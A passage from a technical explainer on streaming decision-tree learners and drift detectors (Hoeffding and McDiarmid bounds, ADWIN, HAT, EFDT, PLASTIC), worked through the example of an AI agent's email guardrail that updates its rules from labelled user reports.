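Matuszyk and colleagues replaced information gain with accuracy gain, the improvement in the share of examples that the tree classifies correctly. Each example counts as 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, so accuracy is an average of these values. In the same simulation, using accuracy gain with the doubled ε resulted in only 22 errors and required 37 examples on average.

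That result comes from one artificial distribution with two fields, and accuracy gain can miss useful splits. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming Data* (De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2017) explains that a split has no accuracy gain unless its new leaves predict different verdicts. Suppose a refusal rule is right 70% of the time, and a split would produce one group where it is right 95% of the time and another where it is right 55% of the time. The leaves for both groups would still predict refusal, so the accuracy gain is zero, even though the second group needs further division.

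Rutkowski and colleagues kept the usual measures and changed the inequality. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent examples, provided that replacing one example cannot change the result by more than a known amount. They proved that replacing one of N examples changes the gap between two Gini gains by at most 8/N, which gives

ε = 8 sqrt(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

This needs 64 times as many examples as the original formula with R = 1. For information gain, a factor in the hundreds that grows with the logarithm of N replaces the 8, and the number of examples needed grows with the square of that factor. In one case from the paper, with three classes and δ = 0.05, ε is still 0.847 after 500,000 examples.

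Leaves rarely pass such a strict test. In Rutkowski and colleagues' simulations, the tree remained a single node when the training sets were small, so they restored the tie threshold of 0.05. With their Gini formula and δ = 10^-7, that threshold lets a leaf split after about 206,000 examples, even if no split is clearly best. In *Decision Trees for Mining Data Streams Based on the Gaussian Approximation*, the same group later described its McDiarmid trees as time-consuming and proposed an approximate method instead.

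De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi found a remaining gap in the McDiarmid repair. It limits how far the measured gain strays from its own expected value, but that expected value is not the true gain. In the example of the two emails, an irrelevant field has a true gain of zero but often scores 1 bit, so its expected score is well above zero. Their bounds include this bias. For the Gini index with m examples and two verdicts, the estimate for each split is within

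ε = sqrt((8/m) ln(2/δ)) + 4/sqrt(m)

of the true value, and the two leading splits must differ by more than 2ε.

The table below applies these formulas to two verdicts, with δ = 10^-7 and a single check. The last column shows how many permitted emails to the audit firm a split needs to pass at the earlier leaf with 400 refusals, assuming no other field has any gain.

| Test | Examples for a gap of 0.1 | Audit-firm permissions needed |
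|---|---|---|
| Information gain, original ε | 806 | 9 |
| Information gain, doubled ε | 3,220 | 21 |
| Accuracy gain, doubled ε (Matuszyk and colleagues) | 3,220 | 131 |
| Gini, McDiarmid (Rutkowski and colleagues) | 51,600 | No number is enough |
| Gini, including bias (De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi) | 97,300 | No number is enough |
| Information gain, McDiarmid (Rutkowski and colleagues) | 222 million | No number is enough |

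The middle column compares the tests only roughly, because a gap of 0.1 is relatively larger on the Gini scale, where a two-verdict split can gain at most 0.5, than on the information-gain scale. The last column avoids this problem by using the same cases for every test. Permissions alone can never satisfy the three strictest tests, because once they outnumber the 400 refusals, each further permission makes the leaf purer and reduces the possible gain. Even a perfect split of an evenly mixed leaf would need more than 2,060 examples to pass Rutkowski and colleagues' Gini test.

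The rigorous tests take too long for a guardrail fed by user reports, and in practice tree learners have split without passing them. De Rosa (2016), in *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data*, an earlier version of the work, reported that the McDiarmid bounds produced one-node trees in every experiment, and that the tie threshold caused most splits when switched on. De Rosa left out the threshold and multiplied the bound by an adjustable constant c. On 1,000 synthetic streams, the resulting trees were more accurate than Hoeffding trees with the same number of leaves. But the values of c in that test were all below 2, while the Gini theorem requires at least √8, or about 2.8, so the proof did not cover these trees. Jaworski, Duda and Rutkowski (2017), in *New splitting criteria for decision trees in stationary data streams*, concluded that Hoeffding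 trees are effective but "a purely heuristic procedure".

### Testing until a split passes

Even with a valid inequality, δ limits the risk of error only for one check at a sample size chosen in advance. If a leaf is checked repeatedly and split the first time it passes, each check adds another chance of error. If two fields are equally good, random variation will eventually push the measured gap past any threshold that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far running averages stray from their expected value.

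With δ = 10^-7, repeated checks add little risk of error. A leaf reaches its tie deadline after 17 checks, whose error probabilities add up to at most 1.7 in a million. Operators of a guardrail with few reports would be tempted to use δ = 0.05, which reduces the number of examples needed for a gap of 0.1 from 806 to 150. But after a year of weekly checks, the permitted error probabilities would add up to 260%, so the bound would guarantee nothing over the year.

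The simplest solution is to divide δ among the checks. The k-th check gets δ/(k(k+1)), so the first gets half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares add up to no more than δ, however many checks there are. At five labelled cases a day, with R = 1 and δ = 0.05, a steady gap of 0.1 would pass an uncorrected weekly test in week 5 and the corrected one in week 12.

This method produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true mean simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guardrail can check the intervals and stop at any time. More refined constructions give intervals that shrink in proportion to sqrt(ln ln n / n), only slightly more slowly than an interval for a fixed sample size.

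De Rosa's repair comes closest to this among the tree repairs. It divides δ by a product that grows with the stream's age, the leaf's depth, the number of fields and the number of examples at the leaf. For a root node with eight fields and a Gini gap of 0.1, this roughly doubles the number of examples required, from 97,300 to about 207,000. However, the guarantee applies to the path of one random example, not to every moment in the stream at once. Matuszyk and colleagues argue that their test needs no correction for multiple testing, but their proof covers only the two fields compared within a single check.

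E-values offer another approach, which works like a bet. An e-value is a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Suppose the guardrail wants to know whether a proposed split is better than the current rule. It fixes the new rules in advance and starts with a stake of 1. For each new labelled case, it compares the two versions:

- If the new version is right and the old one is wrong, it multiplies the stake by 1.5.
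- If the old version is right and the new one is wrong, it multiplies the stake by 0.5.
- If they agree, the stake stays the same.

If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however often the guardrail checks. For δ = 0.05, the stake must reach 20, which takes eight wins in a row. For δ = 10^-7, it takes 40 wins in a row. Each loss adds nearly two wins to the requirement. If the guardrail is choosing among 20 possible splits, it can give each one a twentieth of δ. At δ = 0.05, this raises the target from 20 to 400 and the requirement from eight straight wins to 15.

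This test also avoids the problem with information gain, because each case produces its own score. It needs few cases because it checks whether one specific change is an improvement, rather than searching all possible fields for the best one. The drawback is that something else, such as a language model, has to propose the change first.

### What current stream learners do

Stream learners in 2026 still use the formula from 2000. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) describes the standard Hoeffding tree with the original ε, a fixed interval between checks and a tie threshold, and the paper's new trees keep all three. The main change since 2000 is that the most accurate systems combine the votes of many trees, typically 100 in the paper's experiments.

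Some newer trees split on much weaker evidence. In LAST (Local Adaptive Streaming Tree), each leaf has a drift detector that monitors its error rate or its mix of classes. When the detector signals a change, the leaf splits on the best field if that field's gain is above zero, with no margin for chance. In earlier work, single LAST trees outperformed single Hoeffding trees, but Assis and colleagues found LAST weaker in ensembles. On real-world data, ensembles of LAST trees beat ensembles of Hoeffding trees in only 38% of comparisons.

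Assis and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, so that a leaf splits if it passes the periodic Hoeffding test or its detector signals a change. The best version, which monitors the mix of classes, beat the Hoeffding tree in 75% of the real-world comparisons. The improvements were mainly on datasets with six or more classes. The difference was close to zero on problems with two classes, like a guardrail's choice between allowing and refusing, and on the synthetic streams designed to test drift.

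These results suggest that a tree can predict well without a rigorous split bound, at least when labels are plentiful. They are less reassuring for a guardrail with a single rulebase, because a bad split there directly changes what the agent may do. In an ensemble, 99 other trees can outvote the one with the bad split.

### When the examples are not independent draws from one distribution

All the tree bounds above assume that examples are drawn independently from an unchanging distribution. Domingos and Hulten said so in a footnote and advised shuffling stored data that were not in random order. A guardrail can't shuffle cases that have not arrived yet, and its reports are likely to depend on one another and to come from a changing distribution.

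Reports are not independent if one incident produces many of them. Suppose every employee whose email bounces files the same complaint ten times. A leaf with 806 reports then has only about 81 independent ones. If it still uses n = 806, the permitted error probability at a gap of 0.1 is about one in five instead of one in ten million. Removing exact duplicates would help, but complaints from ten colleagues about the same bounced email would be harder to recognise as one piece of evidence.

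Drift breaks the assumption of a single distribution, because the counts at a leaf mix old and new verdicts. If a leaf has counted 400 correct refusals of mail to one firm and the policy changes to allow that mail, the leaf will keep refusing it until its count of permissions exceeds 400. Splitting the leaf cannot speed this up if no field distinguishes emails sent before the change from those sent after it.

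In practice, Hoeffding trees recover from drift better than their theory suggests, partly by accident. In *Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees*, Manapragada, Webb and colleagues (2020) studied the version in MOA, a widely used software library for stream learning. When a leaf splits, its children start with no statistics for choosing their own splits, because the tree no longer has the examples needed to compute them. The researchers built a second version that stored every example and gave new leaves their full history. After a sudden change in the correct labels, the standard tree recovered much faster than the one with full history.

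MOA's version also has a quirk that wipes old counts after drift. A field already used higher up the same path cannot separate the examples any further, so its gain should be zero. During drift, the software can calculate negative gains for the other fields, so the used field ranks highest. The leaf then "splits" on it and sends all later examples to one new leaf with an empty table. Allowing these pointless splits reduced errors on 24 of 32 test streams and made no difference on the other eight. On one stream that alternated between two sets of labels, the error rate fell from 18.8% to 0.7%. Losing the old evidence helped here because it had become wrong, but it would hurt a guardrail whose rules were still right.

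The betting test needs a weaker assumption. As long as the new version is no better than the old, the next case must be no more likely to favour it than to count against it, given everything that has happened so far. The cases do not have to be independent or come from one distribution, so the mix of requests can change. However, evidence from before a policy change still counts. If the auditors' exception had lost ten cases before their contract began, it would need 25 straight wins afterwards, instead of eight, to reach a stake of 20. A guardrail could restart the bet at intervals, but each restart would need its own share of δ.

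Selective reporting violates even this weaker condition. If users report only wrongful refusals, every labelled case favours a more permissive rule, even if that rule would be no improvement overall. The stake then grows because of who files reports, and a smaller δ only delays the mistake. Labelling a random sample of all decisions would fix this, but it would require paying reviewers.

An attacker can choose both the cases and their labels, so δ no longer limits the probability of a wrong split. Under the conditions of the earlier example, nine false reports about the consultancy would pass the original test, just as nine honest reports about the auditors would. Eight would be enough to pass the betting test at δ = 0.05.

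## ADWIN and adaptive trees: detecting drift and replacing outdated branches

A Hoeffding tree discards outdated counts only by accident, when a leaf splits and its counts reset. Later stream learners add a drift detector. In a guardrail, the detector could monitor a sequence with a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one. The best-known detector is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007.

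### ADWIN's test

ADWIN keeps a window of recent values. After each new value, it tries every split of the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any split, ADWIN signals a change and drops old values until no split exceeds the threshold. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, contrast this with a fixed-length window, where the user has to choose between precise estimates and fast reactions without knowing how often the stream will change.

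If the two parts contain n0 and n1 values, and n is their sum, the threshold is

ε_cut = sqrt(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n0 + 1/n1

Because m is always smaller than the length of the shorter part, a few new values provide only weak evidence of a change, however long the history. The n inside the logarithm corrects for testing up to n cuts at once. To save memory, ADWIN stores the window as summaries of blocks of values and tests only the cuts between blocks.

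Suppose the guardrail has judged 1,000 labelled cases with a 5% error rate. The company then appoints the audit firm, and the error rate rises to 30% because the guardrail keeps refusing the auditors' mail. With δ = 0.002, a common default, the 25-point gap exceeds the threshold after about 133 new cases. At five labelled cases a day, that takes nearly four weeks.

The 2007 paper also gives a sharper threshold for practical use, which takes into account the variance σ² of the values in the window:

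ε_cut = sqrt(2σ² ln(2/δ′) / m) + 2 ln(2/δ′) / 3m, where δ′ = δ/ln n

Rare errors have low variance, so this version needs less evidence. It would detect the auditors' arrival after about 57 cases, or 11 to 12 days. It is faster partly because it uses an approximation and a weaker correction for multiple cuts, so the formal guarantees apply only to the first formula.

ADWIN has two guarantees. If the true average has not changed within the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks it at any given step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut at some cut, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving ε_cut takes about four times as much evidence, so guaranteed detection comes much later than typical detection. In the auditors' case, guaranteed detection would take about 940 new cases instead of 133.

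The first guarantee applies to each step separately, so over 5,000 steps at δ = 0.002 it permits up to ten false alarms on average. The bound is loose, so false alarms should be rarer in practice. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee for a whole run of T steps. Setting the error probability for each possible window to about 1/T³ ensures, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, that ADWIN never shrinks its window without a real change. All these results assume that values are independent, and a burst of complaints about one incident would violate that assumption.

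### DDM and the Page-Hinkley test

DDM (Drift Detection Method) tracks the error rate p over the n cases since its last reset, without keeping a window. It also computes the standard error s = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n) and stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and signals drift at three. The method is simple and often fast, but it does not correct for repeating the test after every case.

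The Page-Hinkley test, which dates from 1954, adds up small deviations. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a form that sums how far each value lies above the average, minus an allowance τ, and signals drift when the sum passes a threshold. Common software measures the sum from its lowest point so far. A persistent rise in errors larger than τ therefore eventually triggers an alarm.

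### When harmful requests are rare

The allowance matters because a guardrail's most serious failure may hardly affect its total error. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the guardrail's miss rate jumps from 5% to 50%. Missed harmful requests rise from 0.05% to 0.5% of all requests, so total error rises by only 0.45 percentage points.

The table gives the approximate number of new requests ADWIN would need at δ = 0.002. It assumes that the guardrail had already classified a million requests, that it wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate ones throughout, and that every request has a correct label.

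| ADWIN threshold | Monitoring all errors | Monitoring harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|
| First formula | 1,210,000 requests | 4,200 requests (42 harmful) |
| Variance formula | 22,000 requests | 2,400 requests (24 harmful) |

With the first formula, about 6,000 harmful requests would get through before the detector on total error signalled, compared with 21 for the detector on harmful requests. The variance formula narrows the gap, with about 110 getting through compared with 12. That improvement depends on the guardrail making few other mistakes. If it wrongly refused 10% of legitimate requests, the 22,000 would rise to about 95,000, because fluctuations in false refusals would hide the rise in missed harms.

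With the usual settings (an allowance τ of 0.005 and a threshold of 50), Page-Hinkley would signal a change in total error only by chance, because the rise of 0.0045 is smaller than the allowance. If it monitored only harmful requests, it would signal after about 110 of them.

The assumption that every request is labelled is the least realistic. If reviewers label a random 1% of requests, the million earlier requests provide only 10,000 labelled ones, and the gap in total error will typically never pass either threshold, however many new requests arrive. A detector that monitors only harmful requests and uses the variance formula would still detect the change after about 52 new labelled harmful requests, but collecting them would take about 520,000 requests overall.

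An operator could speed this up by sending known attacks to the guardrail in a test environment. After 100 such tests, about 52 more would be enough to detect the same jump, which would take just over five days at ten tests a day. These tests would catch a bad split that let known attacks through, but not a drop in protection caused by a new style of attack, because the operator's collection would not include attacks of that style.

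### Replacing a branch

Once a detector signals a change, the tree still has to be updated. Hulten, Spencer and Domingos (2001) introduced an early method for this, CVFDT, an adaptive version of VFDT. It keeps counts over a fixed window of recent examples, adding each new example and subtracting the one that leaves the window. When another field appears better to test at a node than the current one, CVFDT grows an alternate subtree beside the old branch and replaces the branch once the alternate is more accurate.

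CVFDT runs this process on a fixed schedule. According to Bifet and Gavaldà, by default it checks for outdated tests every 10,000 examples, trains any alternate subtree on the next 9,000, and compares it with the old branch on another 1,000. In a guardrail that receives five labels a day, these checks would be more than five years apart.

Bifet and Gavaldà's Hoeffding Adaptive Tree (HAT) replaces the schedule with detectors. In its main version, an ADWIN instance replaces each count at each node, so every count drops old data at its own pace. When one of these detectors signals a change, the tree starts an alternate subtree at that node. The old branch keeps making decisions until there is evidence that the alternate has a lower error.

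Detectors inside the tree can catch a local change after fewer cases, which is also why it helps to monitor harmful requests separately. Suppose a fifth of all labelled cases reach the branch for confidential mail, and the auditors' arrival raises the error there from 5% to 30%, so total error rises by only five percentage points. After 5,000 earlier cases, detecting the change in total error with ADWIN's first formula would take about 11,200 new cases. Detecting it at the branch would take 133 of the branch's cases, or about 665 overall.

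Bifet and Gavaldà tested HAT on an artificial stream with two classes and five fields, each with five possible values. They swapped the two labels after every N examples, so every correct rule became wrong. They measured errors by testing on each example before training on it. They ran CVFDT with three window lengths, and the table shows its best result for each speed of change.

| Labels swapped every | HAT error | CVFDT error, best window |
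|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 41.3% | 49.9% |
| 10,000 examples | 30.4% | 39.5% |
| 100,000 examples | 21.4% | 28.6% |

The best window length for CVFDT was different in each row, and a user would not know in advance which to choose. HAT does not require the user to set a window length. Adding naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to HAT's leaves reduced its error further, to 13.9% at the slowest speed.

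A complete reversal favours a method that replaces whole branches. In another test, Bifet and Gavaldà changed only a numerical cut-off in the labelling rule and added 10% noise. HAT and the best CVFDT differed by at most 0.3 points, but HAT took about four times as long to run.

HAT's main attraction for a guardrail is that it does not discard a working branch at the first alarm, which directly protects against catastrophic restructuring. However, it treats all errors alike when it compares branches. It would promote an alternate branch that prevents ten false refusals but allows five more leaks, because that branch makes fewer errors overall. A guardrail would need to compare missed harms separately or give them more weight.

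### Dropping a rule

A flat set of rules is easier to repair than a tree, because removing one rule leaves the others in place. Gama and Kosina introduced a learner that builds such sets from a stream in *Learning Decision Rules from Data Streams*. Its successors are called VFDR (Very Fast Decision Rules). Each rule starts broad and gains conditions when enough examples support them, as determined by the same kind of bound that a Hoeffding tree uses. The first matching rule decides in an ordered set, while all matching rules contribute in an unordered one.

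*Handling Time Changing Data with Adaptive Very Fast Decision Rules* (2012) presents the adaptive version, which gives each rule its own drift test and removes the rule when its performance deteriorates. AMRules (Adaptive Model Rules) applies the same idea to rules that predict numbers, with a Page-Hinkley test on each rule's error. Gama and Kosina compared their original rule learner with VFDT and with C4.5rules, an established method that learns from a stored dataset, and found its results competitive. That comparison supports rules as an alternative to trees, but it did not isolate the effect of removing deteriorating rules.

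Removing a rule is riskier in a guardrail than in an ordinary classifier. Suppose the refusal rule for confidential mail handles 100 emails a week, of which 30 now go to the auditors. Its error has risen from almost nothing to 30%, so its test signals drift and the learner deletes it. If the guardrail allows whatever no rule forbids, the company now has 70 leaks a week instead of 30 false refusals. HAT's comparison would prevent this, because a branch that allows everything has an error of 70%. A rule learner could get the same safeguard by keeping the old rule active until a narrower one has outperformed it.

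### How the detectors compare

Bifet also worked with Cerqueira and colleagues on a 2026 benchmark of 14 detectors. They injected a single change into each of seven shuffled real-world datasets, ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and change, and tuned the detectors on the other six datasets. One kind of change swapped the labels of a class without altering the inputs, much as the auditors' contract changes the right verdict on an email. Another rearranged the input fields without changing the labels.

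The scores below are F1 scores for detecting sudden changes. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes the detector found.

| Detector | Labels swapped | Inputs rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.00 | 0.98 |

SEED compares older and newer blocks of results, much as ADWIN does, and STEPD compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy. Even these two did poorly on swapped labels. When the labels changed gradually, only about 5% of ADWIN's alarms were correct. The benchmark also gave detectors up to 2,500 labelled examples to respond, which the company would need 500 days to collect.

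Page-Hinkley did better in another benchmark, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), which tested ten detectors with default settings on 16 datasets. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley responded more slowly but gave fewer false alarms, which kept their combined scores competitive.

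Part of the disagreement may come from the classifier whose errors the detectors monitor. On one gradually changing stream, Iovine and colleagues scored three detectors on a measure that rewards fast detection and long gaps between false alarms. DDM had the best score (29.6) when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier and the worst (1.1) when it monitored a Hoeffding tree. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a guardrail, especially if the guardrail partly corrects its own errors while the detector is collecting evidence of them.

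In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) also warns about default settings. On artificial streams of 20,000 examples, ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in which a numerical cut-off moved, and DDM had a false-alarm rate of 65%. Oda then tried to tune each detector to give no false alarms on unchanging streams. DDM gave false alarms at every setting tested, and Page-Hinkley avoided them only at a setting that missed every change in the cut-off.

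### When most traffic has no label

Detectors such as ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley usually monitor errors, so they need labels showing which verdicts were right. If a guardrail receives only complaints, every value in the error stream is 1, the average never changes and ADWIN never signals. The operator could count every decision without a complaint as correct, but then adding a complaint button would look like drift. Decisions that allowed harm nobody noticed would also count as correct.

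Late labels cause a more predictable problem. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 and 2,000 examples, detection of real drift was delayed by the same amounts, from 1,300 examples after the change to 2,300 and 3,300.

Monitoring the requests needs no labels but can reveal only virtual drift, as ABCD(X)'s scores in the benchmark table show. In Oda's experiments, an input detector found a change in the inputs within 1,000 examples but missed every change in the right answers. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) add in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that such detectors are more prone to false alarms and may need a lot of data.

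The guardrail's refusal rate is another signal that needs no labels. It would rise when the guardrail started refusing the auditors' mail, but more attacks could also raise it. In the rare-harm example, the refusal rate would fall by 0.45 points, the same change that made total error hard to use.

Oda's own method separates the two kinds of drift with two classifiers trained to tell old examples from new ones. One receives only the input, and the other also receives the label. If the label makes old and new examples easier to tell apart, the right answer for a given input has changed. In 40 runs, the method had no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type correctly each time, but it usually took longer to detect drift than the simpler detectors. It still needs labels to recognise real drift.

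The distinction affects what to do after an alarm, a question that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) says is missing from the work on detectors. When only the inputs had changed, retraining in Oda's test used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by 0.2 points. After an alarm raised without labels, a guardrail could instead have people review a sample of the unfamiliar requests, which would take less work. If mail to an audit firm surged, someone would then check for a contract instead of the rules changing immediately.

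### When an old pattern returns

Forgetting works well when the past is irrelevant, but some of what a guardrail forgets will become correct again. HAT's test with swapped labels is an extreme case, since the stream alternated between just two states. HAT did not store what it had learned about the previous state, so it had to relearn it after each swap. This helps explain why its error was highest when the swaps were most frequent. A learner that stored both trees would only have needed to detect the swap and switch trees.

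Stream learners differ in how much past data they keep. In *Forgetful Forests*, Yuan, Sun and Shasha (2022) reduce the stored data when accuracy falls and discard all the old data when the learner does no better than guessing. In *Efficient Data Stream Classification via Probabilistic Adaptive Windows*, Bifet, Read and colleagues keep some older examples alongside the recent ones. The older examples retain information about earlier states, but some of their labels are wrong after real drift.

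A rulebase can store old rules without letting them influence decisions. When the auditors' access lapses in June, the guardrail could deactivate the permission but keep it with its counts. In spring, it could test the old permission against new labelled cases before reactivating it, which should take far fewer cases than learning the exception again. Oda's method could help recognise when the earlier pattern returns. On a stream of insect-sensor data recorded at varying temperatures, it identified three separate periods as having nearly the same relationship between inputs and labels.

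Rules against rare attacks need protection from a different kind of forgetting. CVFDT's window covers the whole stream, so traffic to busier branches pushes out the evidence for these rules. An attack that appears once in 100,000 requests will usually be absent from a window of 50,000. HAT's detectors count only the cases that reach their own node, so a rule that receives no traffic for a year keeps all its evidence. The detector drops that evidence only when new cases contradict it.

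## The Extremely Fast Decision Tree and PLASTIC: what is lost when a split is revised

HAT keeps an outdated branch in use until its replacement is more accurate. The Extremely Fast Decision Tree (EFDT), which Manapragada and colleagues published in 2018, splits on weaker evidence than a Hoeffding tree and keeps re-testing its splits. When a better split emerges, EFDT deletes everything below the old one without first growing a replacement.

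### Splitting early and correcting later

A Hoeffding leaf splits when its best field's gain exceeds the second-best's by more than ε. EFDT instead compares the best field with not splitting, which has a gain of zero. The difference is greatest when two fields are equally good, like the recipient and the purpose of the auditors' mail. In that example, the Hoeffding leaf could not split until its tie deadline, but an EFDT leaf could split on either field at the ninth permission.

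*An Eager Splitting Strategy for Online Decision Trees in Ensembles* (Manapragada, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with two fields. An item is purple if the first field is red and the second is blue, and white otherwise. EFDT makes its first split after 8 or 9 items, and the Hoeffding tree after about 69. EFDT splits sooner because it compares the better field with no split, a difference of 0.46 bits. The Hoeffding tree compares it with the other field, a difference of only 0.15 bits, which takes more items to confirm.

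Early splits are often wrong, so EFDT also keeps counts at the nodes it has already split. In the 2018 experiments, it checked leaves every 200 examples and internal nodes every 2,000. If another field leads the current one by more than ε, EFDT deletes the subtree below the node and splits on the new field, creating leaves with empty tables. If having no split is better by more than ε, it deletes the subtree and turns the node into a leaf.

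Manapragada and colleagues proved that EFDT's tree converges in probability to the one a learner would build from unlimited data, provided the distribution never changes and no two fields have identical gains. A Hoeffding tree has no such guarantee because it never corrects a wrong split. The proof does not bound how far accuracy can fall while the tree is converging.

The re-test also does not account for the size of the subtree it would delete, and ε shrinks as examples accumulate. With δ = 10^-7, a competing field needs a lead of 0.063 bits at the root after 2,000 examples, but only 0.009 bits after 100,000, when the tree below may be much larger.

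### Counting the losses from one revision

Suppose that most of the company's outside mail was confidential at first, so the tree's first test was whether the recipient is outside the company. The new sales office then starts emailing price lists. After 2,000 labelled cases, the tree looks like this, with the number of cases that belong at each leaf:

```
recipient outside the company?
├─ no: allow                      400
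└─ yes: file confidential?
   ├─ no: allow                 1,000
   └─ yes: purpose is audit?
      ├─ no: refuse               550
      └─ yes: allow                50
```

Every verdict is correct. But if 300 of the 400 internal emails were confidential, testing confidentiality at the root would now gain 0.41 bits, compared with 0.11 for testing the recipient. The lead of about 0.31 is far above the required 0.063, so EFDT replaces the root:

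```
file confidential?
├─ no: allow                    1,100
└─ yes: refuse                    900
```

Only one of the three tests remains. The leaf for confidential mail refuses everything because 550 of its 900 cases were refusals, so it blocks the 300 confidential emails between colleagues and the 50 to the auditors. Accuracy on the same 2,000 cases falls from 100% to 82.5%, and all 350 errors are regressions. The drift was purely virtual because more price lists arrived but the correct verdict for each kind of email stayed the same.

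The revision could also have caused leaks. If colleagues had sent each other 600 confidential files instead of 300, the root would still have changed, but permissions would have outnumbered refusals in the new leaf by 650 to 550. The guardrail would then have allowed all 550 harmful emails.

EFDT can relearn the lost rules, but slowly. If the original mix of cases continues and each leaf checks whether to split every 200 cases, the recipient test returns after about 444 more cases and the auditors' exception after another 667. At five labelled cases a day, the staff wait three months and the auditors more than seven.

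Losses can be much larger in bigger trees. *Leveraging Plasticity in Incremental Decision Trees* (Heyden, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) describes a synthetic stream with ten binary fields and five classes on which EFDT's accuracy fell by almost 50% after a revision. Recovery took about 30,000 examples, which the company would need 16 years to collect. This is a clear case of catastrophic restructuring, because the tree had already learned what it then got wrong.

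### How PLASTIC keeps the leaves

Heyden and colleagues' alternative, PLASTIC, uses EFDT's tests for splitting and revising but rearranges the subtree instead of deleting it. This is possible because the order of the conditions on a path does not affect which cases satisfy them all. For example, "outside the company, then confidential" selects the same emails as "confidential, then outside the company".

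To move a test to the top of a subtree, PLASTIC does the following:

1. It separates the subtree into branches. If a branch already contains the chosen test, everything below that test stays intact.
2. If a branch lacks the test, PLASTIC adds it at the leaf.
3. It moves the test to the top of each branch.
4. It joins the branches again one at a time, following the path they share and attaching each new branch where it diverges.

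In the company's tree, the branch for internal mail has no confidentiality test, so PLASTIC adds one. The other branches already have it. The rebuilt tree is:

```
file confidential?
├─ no: recipient outside the company?
│  ├─ no: allow
│  └─ yes: allow
└─ yes: recipient outside the company?
   ├─ no: allow
   └─ yes: purpose is audit?
      ├─ no: refuse
      └─ yes: allow
```

The tree has one more leaf than before, and one of its tests is redundant, but all 2,000 verdicts are unchanged. PLASTIC resets the counts at the rearranged internal nodes below the new root, because they no longer describe the cases that pass through those nodes. The reset does not affect predictions, which come from the leaves.

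PLASTIC does not always preserve the old subtree exactly. If the new test uses a different numerical cut-off from an old one, PLASTIC adjusts the old cut-off and removes branches that no case can reach any more. To limit running time, it also cuts the rearranged subtree at a maximum depth, which was five in the experiments, so an exception that depends on six conditions could still disappear.

### Accuracy before and after a revision

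EFDT is usually more accurate than a Hoeffding tree despite its sudden drops in accuracy. In the 2018 tests on 12 large datasets, it was more accurate on most and slightly less accurate on three particle physics simulations. Heyden and colleagues later compared the trees on nine synthetic streams without drift and 14 real-world streams, using prequential evaluation.

| Tree | Average accuracy, synthetic | Average accuracy, real-world |
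|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 79.7% | 64.8% |
| EFDT | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| PLASTIC | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| PLASTIC-A | 86.5% | 77.8% |

PLASTIC-A adds a drift detector for the whole tree and trains a replacement in the background when accuracy changes.

PLASTIC is only slightly more accurate than EFDT on average, but it was up to 50% more accurate just after a revision, when accuracy matters most for a guardrail. On one synthetic stream, where the task was to read digits from a faulty display, the average difference was only 0.5 points even though EFDT had large temporary drops in accuracy. Heyden and colleagues point out that such drops are a problem in safety- and security-critical applications.

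Heyden and colleagues also report that PLASTIC had fewer and milder drops on ten of the 14 real-world streams. The correct number appears to be nine, because on one of the ten neither tree revised a split and their results were identical. Two environmental-monitoring streams account for more than 60% of the average gain of 2.5 points. Heyden and colleagues suspect that conditions on these streams recur, for example between day and night, which would favor a tree that retains what it learned earlier.

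Another weakness is that many of the real-world streams contain long runs of the same label. On six of the 14, repeating the previous label was more accurate than any of the trees. On the other eight, average accuracy was 55.6% for the Hoeffding tree, 63.0% for EFDT and 65.8% for PLASTIC, so the ranking stays the same.

### When forgetting helps

PLASTIC's results seem to conflict with the earlier finding, from the 2020 study *Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees*, that Hoeffding trees recover from drift faster because new leaves start with empty tables. The study also found 13 design decisions that the published algorithms leave open but that can affect accuracy. Several of them make the software forget. Manapragada, Webb and colleagues then made it forget deliberately by clearing a leaf's tables and verdict totals whenever a field already used on the path again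 came out best. They report that this worked very well on their drifting streams.

Other details change how quickly a tree splits. The published Hoeffding algorithm averages the gains from successive checks, while MOA uses only the latest. Using only the latest gave lower error on 19 test streams and higher error on 10. In MOA, a new leaf also inherits verdict totals from its parent, and the next Hoeffding test counts them as if the leaf had seen those examples itself. This had little effect on accuracy, but in a guardrail it would let one report help justify two splits. With all these details combined, the software beat the plain algorithm on every drifting stream in the study, so published scores depend partly on the software used.

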